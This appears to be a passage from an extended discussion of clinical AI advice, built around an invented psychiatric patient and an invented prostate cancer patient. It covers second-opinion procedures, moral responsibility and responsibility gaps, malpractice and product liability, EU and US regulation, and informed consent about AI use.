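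The procedure works because the second person has no first answer to defend. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice the rate at which people who saw the advice adopted it. They were worse at stopping errors, and rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong. Applied to the invented example, these rates give the following results:

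| How the clinician uses the system | Right among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Works without it | 750 |
| Sees the advice and then decides | 792 |
| Calls in a second clinician when they disagree | 832 |
| Always defers | 850 |

A second clinician recovers most of the accuracy the first loses by rejecting good advice, but only if the system is usually right. When the AI was wrong, this two-clinician procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining decisions that people had made separately, and no hospital has yet shown that tired colleagues would behave the same way. Every case also had a known answer, unlike most decisions about admission.

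The procedure required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Owen's hospital could manage that, because its tumour board already meets and a few days' delay will rarely harm a man with localised prostate cancer. Ruth's hospital may have only one psychiatrist on duty. If she had to wait until morning for a second opinion, the software's disagreement alone would have kept her there overnight. A colleague could give a quicker opinion by phone, but should hear about Ruth before hearing the score.

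## Who is morally responsible when the advice is wrong

Even a careful second opinion will sometimes lead to a bad decision, and afterwards the patient or the family will want to know who was responsible. That can mean at least four things:

- causing the harm, or doing something without which it would not have happened
- being to blame for it, which means having acted badly without a good excuse
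- having to explain it to the people it affected
- having to put it right, for example by apologising, paying compensation or fixing the fault

Suppose a clerk files another patient's admission under Ruth's name. Her score rises, and the doctors who see it detain her. The clerk and the doctors both helped cause the detention, but the person most to blame may be a manager who knew that the hospital often mixed up records and did nothing. Ruth will expect an explanation from the doctors who signed the papers, but only the hospital can correct her record and compensate her.

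A person can owe an explanation without being to blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The driver's answer might be only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time. Kiener concedes that most philosophers don't count this as genuine moral responsibility. Still, most people would think badly of a psychiatrist who made a reasonable decision about Ruth and then refused to talk to her family after her death.

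### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody is responsible for some of the harm done by AI comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee what would happen.
2. Nobody has enough control over a particular output of a machine that has learned its own rules, or can foresee it well enough.
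3. So when such an output causes harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias contrasts learning machines with ordinary products. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns fits neither case, because its maker can't predict exactly what it will do. Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err on the side of false alarms, since missing a cancer is worse. A false alarm can still do serious harm, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for that harm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand.

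The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning during use. Developers can test a model that no longer changes, as they did with the one behind Owen's test.

Even for machines that keep learning, the premise about foresight is doubtful. Nobody could have predicted that the model would give Ruth a high score. But if the model is like Sheu's, her hospital can know that about 88 of every 100 people with such a score will not need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year. If the hospital detains everyone with such a score, it can foresee that it will detain many people needlessly, even though it doesn't know which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee against any particular error. That seems too quick, because a carmaker that knows one in a thousand of its brakes will fail isn't excused by not knowing which ones.

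The premise about control is also weaker in medicine than it looks, because people choose whether to build the model, buy it, test it and act on its score, which can't detain anyone by itself. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) reports Ezio Di Nucci's view that responsibility lies with whoever chose to delegate the task to the machine. This is a good answer to a hospital that blames its software, but a psychiatrist on a night shift may have had no say in which software the hospital bought. Kiener goes further and argues that the real difficulty is that many people can be responsible at once, since engineers, testers, regulators and users can all have helped to cause the same accident and had duties to guard against it.

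Other critics accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, and don't find this troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe Simpson and Müller's version of this view, which is that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people haven't yet agreed what reasonable precautions for AI would be. They also note that large organisations raised the same problem, which philosophers call "the problem of many hands", long before AI. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone who did enough to deserve blame.

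Lang and colleagues think that some responsibility gaps are real and that people should fill them voluntarily. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system that has a better record and classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. The system is wrong, and the patient dies. They propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and companies each take on some responsibility for such deaths, even though none of them is strictly to blame.

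A hospital could take responsibility in advance by promising to explain any harm that its software contributes to and to put it right. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take responsibility just by declaring it. A declaration can plausibly create a duty to explain and repair, as any promise can, but it can't make someone blameworthy, because blame depends on what they did. The promise also does little good if the hospital's contract with the developer prevents it from finding out how the model reached its score.

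### Blaming the nearest person, or the computer

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb blame far out of proportion to their control, which protects the technology at their expense. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking down and may well have been partly at fault, but the software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. News coverage nonetheless soon concentrated on the safety driver.

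Ruth's psychiatrist could end up in the same position. They can't inspect the model and may have only minutes to think about its score. People are also generally poor at telling good AI advice from bad. If the hospital's whole defence of the software is that a clinician makes the final decision, every mistake the software contributes to becomes the clinician's mistake.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer got the blame. Elish suggests this was because the technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had already spent months looking for the cause by the time the public heard about the accidents. Neither reason would apply to a suicide two days after a psychiatrist overrode a score, because the warning was on the screen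 and the family will want answers at once. But Elish's main cases come from nuclear power, aviation and cars, so it is a guess that hospitals will treat their doctors the same way.

The opposite danger is that the software gives everyone an excuse. The doctors who detained Ruth can say the score was high, the hospital can say the doctors decided, and the developer can say its product only gives advice. All three statements may be true, and Ruth still has no explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that when more people have a legitimate excuse for a harm, each has less incentive to prevent it.

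The same software can expose a psychiatrist to blame or protect them from it. If Ruth's record contains a high risk score, a psychiatrist who sends her home is open to blame if she dies, while one who has her detained can cite the score as justification. A low score would protect a psychiatrist who sent her home. Neither protection depends on whether a stay in hospital would help her.

### Four bad outcomes

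Responsibility could lie with the clinician, the hospital or the developer, or they could share it. Which answer fits best depends on what might go wrong for Ruth and Owen.

| Outcome | Possible grounds for blame | Who owes an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth goes home against the score and dies | The psychiatrist never asked what had raised the score, or the hospital failed to provide the promised appointment | The psychiatrist and the hospital |
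| Doctors detain Ruth because of the score, and detention harms her | The hospital let staff treat a risk score as a reason to detain, the developer sold it as one, or the doctors were protecting themselves | The doctors and the hospital |
| Owen skips hormone therapy on the test's advice, and the cancer returns | The developer overstated the evidence, or the oncologist misreported the result | The oncologist, with the developer's help |
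| Owen takes hormone therapy against the advice and suffers side effects | The oncologist pressed him to take it on a hunch | The oncologist |

Holding only the clinician responsible works well for the last outcome if the oncologist talked Owen into the drugs. If Owen knew the likely benefit and wanted them anyway, nobody has wronged him. It works badly for Ruth's detention, because her doctors may not have known that the hospital never tested the model on its own patients. Sending Ruth home was reasonable on the evidence even though she died, but holding only the clinician responsible makes it tempting to treat a death as proof of a bad decision.

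The hospital is a better candidate when the harm came from a purchase, a threshold or a shortage of staff. It can also pay compensation, and it sees hundreds of cases while a psychiatrist sees only a few. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the responsibility gap is either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can themselves be responsible. Either way, a hospital can explain and repair a harm. But holding only the hospital responsible would excuse a psychiatrist who knew that Ruth had taken an overdose the night before and forgot.

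The developer is clearly to blame if it sold a risk score as a guide to detention or hid poor test results. It can't be expected to know that Ruth lives with her sister. Still, a developer that chooses the threshold may influence who gets detained more than any single doctor does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar shift in public agencies, where discretion has moved from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts whose work the public rarely sees. Detention is a use of public power, so whoever chose the threshold should have to justify it publicly.

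Shared responsibility fits the four outcomes best, but it can easily result in everyone feeling some regret and nobody acting, so each party needs specific tasks. For example, the treating doctor could talk to the patient or family, the hospital could investigate and compensate, and the developer could be required to provide whatever the investigation needs.

It can be hard to tell even who caused the harm. Based on the trial behind Owen's test, about 15 of every 200 men with his result who skip the drugs will have distant metastases within 15 years, and about 14 of those 15 would have had them even with the drugs. If Owen is one of the 15, the advice probably made no difference. He is still owed an explanation that includes these figures.

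### Why needless detention leaves no trace

If Ruth dies at home, everyone can name the decision that came before her death, but if she is detained needlessly, probably nobody will ever know. She may leave hospital alive and well, and her doctors may believe they saved her. If she loses her job a month later, no coroner will investigate, and the hospital may never hear about it.

If the Pittsburgh study's estimate for judgment-call patients is right, detention caused about ten of every 21 deaths by suicide or overdose among those detained, but nobody can tell which ten. Anyone reviewing one of the 21 cases would probably conclude that the patient had been in danger all along and that the doctors were right to detain them. When a released patient dies, the release seems to be the cause, although detaining such patients would on average have made things worse.

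Owen's side effects are different because he will know what caused them. But a hospital is unlikely to investigate hot flushes in a man whose treatment followed the guidelines.

### Fear of blame in admission decisions

Clinicians know which of their mistakes will get them into trouble. *Risks to the clinician of risk management* (2025) analysed six focus groups with 38 staff from one NHS trust in north-west England who help to decide on psychiatric admissions, including psychiatrists, crisis team staff and approved mental health professionals. They described 64 consequences of their decisions, some remembered and some imagined. Of these, 60 were bad, and 52 fell on the clinicians rather than on patients or anyone else.

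The participants worried about internal investigations, managers and above all the coroner's court, where they might be questioned publicly about their judgement after a death. Some said such experiences had made them more cautious. One described justifying decisions they felt uneasy about with "reams and reams of paperwork" that probably weren't needed.

Participants were also generally expected to avoid admission, and they spoke of feeling that they had failed when they admitted someone. But the consequences they described were unequal, since sending a patient home might lead to an inquest.

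The study can't show how much this fear changes decisions. The clinicians raised the subject in group discussions about how they decide, so the counts reflect what was on their minds. Colleagues may also have encouraged one another. The discussions took place in 2017 and were not about AI. Still, it is reasonable to expect that a high score in the record would make it more frightening to send someone home. A hospital that wants its psychiatrists to override bad scores should tell them beforehand that it will support a reasoned override even if the patient dies. One participant made a similar point about risk-taking in general, and complained that investigations instead listed everything the team had failed to do.

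### What to record

Nobody can explain a decision properly a year later from memory. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) points out that regulations often say what organisations must achieve and leave them to work out how. For decisions like Ruth's and Owen's, a useful record would include:

- the score or recommendation as the clinician saw it, and when they saw it
- the version of the model, its threshold and the patient data it used
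- the clinician's own provisional decision, if they made one before seeing the output
- the reason for following or overriding the advice, in a sentence or two
- reports of any incident in which the software seemed to go wrong, whether or not it harmed anyone

The software can save most of this automatically. The version matters because the developer may update the model before an inquest, and the new version might give Ruth a different score. Clinicians should also have to give a reason when they follow the advice. If only overrides require one, following the score becomes the easier choice on a night shift. Entries should be short, since defensive paperwork can hide the real reason for a decision.

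Incident reports will miss most needless detentions, because nobody recognises them as incidents. A hospital could instead review a random sample of its decisions, both detentions and discharges, without telling the reviewers what happened to the patients. A reviewer who knows that Ruth died will find it hard to be fair about the decision to send her home. The reviewers still couldn't tell which patients detention had harmed, but they could find those whom doctors had detained only because of a high score.

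## Who is legally liable

A patient's lawyer can also use these records in court. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it is narrower than moral responsibility. For example, a psychiatrist can owe Ruth's family an explanation after her death without being legally required to compensate them.

Someone harmed by a decision that AI influenced might sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer. Courts have decided very few such cases, so lawyers mostly predict the results from older rules about careless doctors and faulty products. Those rules vary between countries and, in the United States, between states.

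### What the patient must prove

In a negligence claim against a clinician, the patient must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is the care the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same position, and courts usually base it on what other specialists do. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, write that the patient would have to prove it was unreasonable to follow or reject the AI model's prediction. This is difficult because a model can work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, and the doctor may have had no way of knowing which group this patient was in.

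Causation can be even harder to prove. The patient normally has to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. If Owen skips the drugs and his cancer spreads, there is only about a 7% chance that they would have prevented this, because metastases were almost as common among men with his result who took the drugs as among those who didn't. He would probably lose his case even if his oncologist had been careless. A man with a positive result who missed the drugs because a clinic lost his report would have a much stronger case, because there is a 72% chance that they would have prevented the spread.

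By the Pittsburgh estimate, detention caused about 48% of the deaths by suicide or overdose among detained judgment-call patients. A family relying on this figure alone would narrowly fail to show that detention more likely than not caused the death, but the estimate is far too imprecise for a gap of two percentage points to decide a case. Courts also hear evidence about the individual, and some American states let patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome.

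A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so a patient who can prove a case against an employed doctor can also recover damages from the hospital. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, and the patient may then have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own carelessness, such as choosing the software badly or failing to update it. But courts compare a hospital's care with that of other hospitals, and few hospitals have established practices for checking AI. If few of them test suicide models on their own patients, Ruth's hospital can argue that it was no less careful than the others.

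A patient who brings a product liability claim against the developer must prove that the product's design, manufacture or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the injury. Traditionally, the patient does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A prostate cancer model trained almost entirely on data from white men and sold without a warning about this might be defective in both its design and its warnings.

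American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product. Mello and Guha add that most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. The patient must also explain how and why the software made an error, which few patients could do for an opaque model. Federal law can block claims against makers of devices that passed the strictest review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though few AI devices have gone through that review.

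Under current law, doctors and hospitals carry the burden of liability, according to the legal scholar Sara Gerke (Medical Economics, 2025). Contracts can shift some of it. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to seek terms that make developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for harm from misusing the model.

### When the advice departs from standard care

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when American law would probably hold a doctor liable. They used the example of a woman with ovarian cancer, for whom an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug or, as Dai and Singh (2021), in *AI on Call*, restate the case, five times that dose. The advice can be standard or not, and correct or not, and the doctor can follow it or reject it, which gives eight cases:

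| AI's advice | Correct for this patient? | Doctor | Patient injured? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Yes | Yes |
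| Nonstandard care | No | Rejects | No | No |

The AI's advice does not affect the doctor's liability, shown in the last column. The doctor is liable in both cases where nonstandard treatment injured the patient, although the software recommended that treatment in one case and opposed it in the other. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes any advice that is better than standard care.

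In a passage HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues predict that relying on AI will become a defence for nonstandard treatment well before doctors become liable for rejecting AI advice.

Owen's case is close to the table's nonstandard rows, because guidelines lean towards hormone therapy and his test result counts against it. If he takes the drugs and suffers side effects, his oncologist is fairly safe from liability. If he skips them and the cancer returns, the oncologist is more exposed, though less than the table implies, because the NCCN guidelines list the test as an option and Owen has a say in the decision.

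The table is less useful for Ruth. When psychiatrists split almost evenly over difficult cases, as in the survey by Lavie and colleagues, both admission and discharge may be within the standard of care. A lawsuit would then depend more on how the psychiatrist reached the decision, including whether they asked about an overdose and arranged the appointment.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

American juries may not follow the legal analysis. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the four cases in the table in which the patient is harmed. In March 2020, the researchers recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, and each read one version of the ovarian cancer case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher score meaning less risk of liability. The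 researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing questions about what they had read, but including them did not change the overall result.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and don't use lay juries for these cases.

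| Doctor's response to the AI | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts nonstandard care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects nonstandard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

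In 2020, participants were more forgiving of a doctor who followed an AI's recommendation to give five times the usual dose than of one who gave the usual dose against the AI's advice. Price and colleagues had predicted the reverse. By 2023 the difference had almost disappeared, and it was not statistically significant in any group. Doctors who reject an AI's recommendation of standard care still look worst.

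Every patient in these experiments was harmed, so the computer's advice was always incorrect when the doctor accepted it and correct when the doctor rejected it. The ratings may partly reflect that people forgive a doctor more easily for following incorrect advice than for rejecting correct advice.

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues found something similar in radiology. They gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits and randomly assigned them to one of five versions. In one lawsuit, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the radiologist had not used AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Only a third sided with the patient when the AI had missed the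 bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong.

Whether a clinician reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people assign blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up from March 2026 with 282 people. In both versions of the case, the AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it, but in one the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants faulted the radiologist who read the scan once, and 53% faulted the one who read it twice. This gives Ruth's psychiatrist a legal reason to record a provisional decision before opening the score, whether or not doing so improves the decision.

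None of these participants heard competing experts or argued with other jurors. Most real claims settle, and a judge can end a case before it reaches a jury if the doctor clearly followed standard care. But settlements depend partly on what each side expects a jury to do, so the results matter even to doctors who never go to trial.

### Cases that have reached the courts

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside medicine. Courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a badly designed drug-ordering screen could affect a later case about a model that predicts suicide risk.

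One relevant case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial on the argument that they should have scrutinised the program's output or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave doctors the final decision. Such a term can therefore protect a developer in court, even if it does little to protect patients.

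In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known recent lawsuit involving AI and suicide, a mother sued over a chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, which weakens the argument that software can't be a product. But that was an early ruling, and the boy used the chatbot directly, whereas Ruth's score goes to a psychiatrist. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* still finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

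Doctors do not yet seem to be asking for much legal help with AI. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* examined calls to the Canadian Medical Protective Association's helpline, which serves about 95% of the country's practising doctors. In the two years to February 2025, 46 of the helpline's cases concerned AI. These were requests for advice, not lawsuits, and doctors who used AI without worrying about it would not have called.

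### What is different in psychiatry

Psychiatrists can face lawsuits for releasing a patient and for detaining one. After a suicide, the family usually claims that staff failed to assess the danger properly or to act on it. In England the family may also have a human rights claim. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), a hospital allowed a voluntary patient to go home for two days, and she killed herself. An expert put her risk of suicide at 5% when she left, rising to 10% and then 20% over the next two days. The Supreme Court held that this risk was real and immediate, and that the hospital had failed in its duty to protect her life.

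A lawyer could compare those figures with Ruth's score of about 12%, but this would be misleading because her score covers self-harm over a year, not suicide over two days. A court can only take that difference into account if someone explains what the score measures. Ruth is also not an inpatient, so the same duty may not apply to her.

A stored score is most useful to a family as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. If Ruth dies, her family's lawyer can show that "high risk" was on the screen, and perhaps that the psychiatrist closed the page four seconds after opening it. The hospital's best answer would be that most high-risk scores are false alarms, and that none of them shows whether admission would have helped. Bernstein's results suggest that jurors take error rates into account, so hospitals should keep the model's test results with the scores. Deleting the scores would be a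 bad defence because the gap would look suspicious.

The same score could help Ruth if doctors detained her and she sued. In England, she could claim false imprisonment without proving carelessness or injury, and the hospital would have to show that the law authorised the detention. If the doctors had recorded only a high score as their reason, the justification would be weak, because the law requires a judgement about her disorder and her need for detention. But a detention that followed the proper legal steps is usually lawful even if it later proves unnecessary.

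Psychiatrists can also owe duties to people they have never met. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. State laws now differ widely on this duty, and English courts have been much more reluctant to impose it. A high violence score could support a claim that the therapist should have known of the danger, but it would usually be weak evidence, because it doesn't identify a victim and most people with high scores may never hurt anyone.

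Legislators have protected psychiatrists from some of these lawsuits. Section 139 of England's *Mental Health Act 1983* shields individual staff who use the Act's powers unless they acted in bad faith or without reasonable care, and a patient needs the High Court's permission to sue them. The section does not shield NHS trusts. Many American states protect clinicians who detain people in good faith, and California also protects certain clinicians from liability for what a patient does after release from a 72-hour hold, under some conditions. Where the law protects only decisions to detain, doctors have another reason to detain when in doubt.

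### European and American rules for the software

European patients will soon find it easier to sue AI developers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends product liability to software. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, one of its recitals states that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It will cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

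Patients will still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but courts will be able to order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. These rules help patients when a model is opaque, whereas American plaintiffs struggle to say exactly what went wrong in such cases.

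The directive covers medically recognised harm to a person's psychological health, but not loss of liberty by itself. If software contributed to a needless detention in France or Germany, the patient would also need to show an injury. One false alarm would be weak evidence of a defect if the developer had clearly stated that most flagged patients never harm themselves. The claim would be stronger if the developer had marketed the score as a guide to detention.

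The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* says the directive was meant to set common rules on disclosing information and the burden of proof. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against careless doctors and hospitals still depend on national law.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, but it doesn't create a right to compensation. Developers must manage risks and make human oversight possible, and hospitals must follow the instructions and keep logs. An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once the duties apply, a breach of a safety rule meant to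 prevent a patient's injury could help the patient prove that a product was defective.

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation. According to Katten's summary, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is likely to fall outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate. Software that analyses images, gives time-critical instructions or does not show its reasoning is likely to face oversight.

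Owen's test reads images of his biopsy, so it would not qualify for the exclusion. Ruth's score is harder to classify. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that software predicting future heart risk from established clinical data can stay outside regulation, but would be a device if it predicted an imminent event. By analogy, a model that predicts self-harm over a year might stay outside regulation, while one that predicts it over the next two days might not. This could encourage developers to predict over a year, although an emergency psychiatrist needs to know about the next few days. The FDA has not said exactly when a decision is time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

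The FDA also no longer intends to enforce its device rules for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate". The decision about hormone therapy for a man like Owen would be a poor fit for this exception, since he has two reasonable options.

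State law governs most American malpractice claims, and some states have begun to regulate AI directly. Illinois prohibited AI therapy in August 2025, according to a reference cited in AJMC (2026). Such a ban would not obviously apply to Ruth's hospital, because a risk score for a psychiatrist is not therapy.

General-purpose language models fit these rules badly when doctors use them informally. If Ruth's psychiatrist pastes her notes into a chatbot and follows the answer, the hospital won't have tested the model for this use, and the developer will probably say it never sold the chatbot as a medical tool. The psychiatrist is the easiest person to sue and would have to defend the decision as their own. Covington notes that the new FDA guidance doesn't address software for patients. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that ordinary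 malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot. Its example is a chatbot that found no interaction between Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a combination a prescriber should recognise as dangerous.

### How reforms would change clinicians' incentives

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports the view that fear of lawsuits stops doctors from consulting AI in uncertain cases, where a second opinion could help most. Doctors who consult AI and then reject its advice create evidence against themselves. A good reform would remove that fear but keep the incentive to check the AI's advice.

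*Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2023) proposes making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises. Liability would shift to a developer that withheld information the hospital needed to adapt and monitor the software. Hospitals would have a strong reason to test models locally, and developers would have a reason to share their results. Psychiatrists would have less to fear personally, but a hospital worried about lawsuits over suicides might still press its staff to detain everyone with a high score.

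Legislators could instead divide liability between the clinician, the hospital and the developer. If the developer always had to pay 30% of the damages, for example, it could not use its licence terms to shift the whole cost to doctors. Each party would have some reason to prevent harm. But a psychiatrist responsible for only a small share could still be sued, and people fear being questioned in public as well as paying damages. A court would also still have to decide whether anyone had been negligent.

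New Zealand's no-fault system pays people injured by treatment without deciding who was careless, and largely bars them from suing for the same injury. A similar scheme would make Ruth's psychiatrist less afraid to override a bad score, and would let patients get money without examining a model's code. It would also weaken the financial reason to be careful, so regulators would have to punish hospitals that used untested software. Patients would still need to prove causation, which is the hardest part of both Owen's claim and Ruth's.

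A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. The simplest version would protect doctors who follow a validated system, but it would make overriding the system always legally riskier than agreeing with it. That would discourage overrides, even those based on good new information. If the validated system were a suicide score, the rule could also protect a doctor who detained Ruth on the score alone.

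A better version would protect doctors who consulted a locally tested system, looked for facts it lacked and recorded an honest reason for their decision, whichever way they decided. The protection would have to exclude plainly careless reasons, or doctors could escape liability by recording any reason at all. If hospitals were also liable, injured patients could claim from the organisation that chose the software, and Ruth's psychiatrist would have no legal reason to prefer detention to discharge.

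## What to tell patients who can consent

A record of the oncologist's reasons may protect the oncologist in court, but Owen needs to hear those reasons before he decides. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about how much he should hear about the software, partly because people use the word "consent" for four different things:

- consent to a treatment, such as Owen's agreement to have radiotherapy without hormone therapy
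- notice that AI contributed to the advice, which by itself gives him no power to object
- permission to process data, such as sending images of his biopsy to the company that runs the model
- a right to refuse AI involvement, so that his doctors would have to advise him without the model

Owen could have any one of these without the others. He might sign a form that lets a company analyse his biopsy but never learn that the result led his oncologist to advise against the drugs. The hospital might also not ask him to sign anything, because European and American privacy laws generally let it use a patient's records for that patient's care without separate permission. Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) points out that patients can also be data donors and, in some cases, research subjects. Owen's agreement to be treated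 shouldn't count as agreement to help train the company's next model.

Giving patients a right to refuse AI would require the most from hospitals. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended such a right in 2020, arguing that patients may act on rational concerns about the future, for example that AI will take control of important institutions. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, replies that this right would let patients refuse far too much, since people also have rational concerns about how insurers manage care. Once ordinary scanners rely on machine learning, a hospital might also have to run a second set without it for patients who object.

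Both replies are weak in Owen's case, because his oncologist could skip the test and follow the guideline. Patients should probably be able to refuse AI when an acceptable alternative is already available. But Owen could use that right only if he heard about the model before his oncologist ordered the test, because the oncologist couldn't forget the result after seeing it.

### What the law makes doctors disclose

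*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that American states are split roughly evenly between two tests for what doctors must tell patients. Under the first, from *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would in the circumstances. Under the second, from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), they must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The patient in *Canterbury* was a young man who had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him. Lawyers call information "material" if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding.

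In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted a version of the patient's test and extended it, so that a risk also counts as material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would care about it.

The doctor's test is hard to apply to a new tool, because doctors have no settled habit of mentioning it. In the American survey of 204 oncologists, about four in five said patients should consent to the use of AI models in treatment decisions, but their answers don't show whether doctors actually ask for that consent.

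A patient who sues also has to prove more than non-disclosure. Cohen lists the usual requirements: the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk, that risk came about, the patient or a reasonable person in their place would otherwise have chosen differently, and no exception such as an emergency applied. In some states, the duty to disclose applies only to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it might not cover decisions about drugs there.

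### Whether the use of AI is material

Cohen starts from an invented case much like Owen's. A doctor recommends removing a man's prostate instead of monitoring his cancer. She explains the operation and its risks but doesn't mention that she based her advice on an AI system's analysis of his records. Cohen asks what the AI most resembles, and from that he concludes that her silence would not, in general, break American law.

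If AI resembles the other things that shape a doctor's advice, the doctor has no duty to mention it. Doctors rely on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and most people would find it odd if a doctor listed all of these.

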